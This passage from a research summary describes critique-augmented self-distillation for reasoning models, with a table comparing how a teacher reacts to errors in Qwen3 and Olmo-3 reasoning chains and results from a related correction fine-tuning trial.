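Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires separate reasoning, which a teacher that only computes probabilities does not do. They therefore add a step in which a model reads the problem, the reference solution and the student's chain of reasoning, then writes a critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains the fault. The teacher sees this critique instead of the solution. The table below shows how this changed the signal at errors on the mid-level DeepMath problems. A positive reaction means the teacher responds more at errors than elsewhere, and a negative figure in the last column means the teacher makes the student's erroneous words less probable.

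| Model | Teacher reads | Reaction at the error | Effect on the student's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | solution | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| | its own critique | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.99 | −0.90 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | solution | +0.21 | −0.09 |
| | its own critique | +0.54 | −0.39 |
| | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.96 | −0.50 |

The critic is given the same solution as the ordinary teacher, so the improvement comes from searching for the error. The improvement depends heavily on the critic's ability. GPT-5.2 found a marked error in 57% to 67% of wrong chains, depending on the problems, while Qwen3-1.7B found one in about 20%. With a strong critic, the teacher also favoured words such as "wait" and "but" after errors, which it did not do when given only the solution.

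A better training signal has not yet produced a measured gain on the AIME. Maniparambil and colleagues trained only on logic puzzles, and their larger experiment used 320 puzzles for 100 steps. Their method beat both GRPO and ordinary self-distillation on other kinds of puzzles, and it kept most of that advantage when the student model wrote its own critiques.

They also inserted critiques into Olmo-3-32B-Think's wrong reasoning chains on 19 hard mathematics problems that it had failed eight times. The model then succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 4.3% when they only prompted it to correct itself. The critic had access to the reference solution, so the model had outside help. None of the replications tested this method.

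In a related trial, Qiu and Agarwal located errors in Qwen3 reasoning chains, gave the teacher the solution and had it write corrections, then fine-tuned the students on the corrections that reached the right answer. The students became better at predicting the corrections, but not at recovering from errors by themselves. When this fine-tuning replaced self-distillation entirely, the average score on five exams fell by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it used only about 100 problems per model and the untrained models already solved around 90% of the held-out problems.
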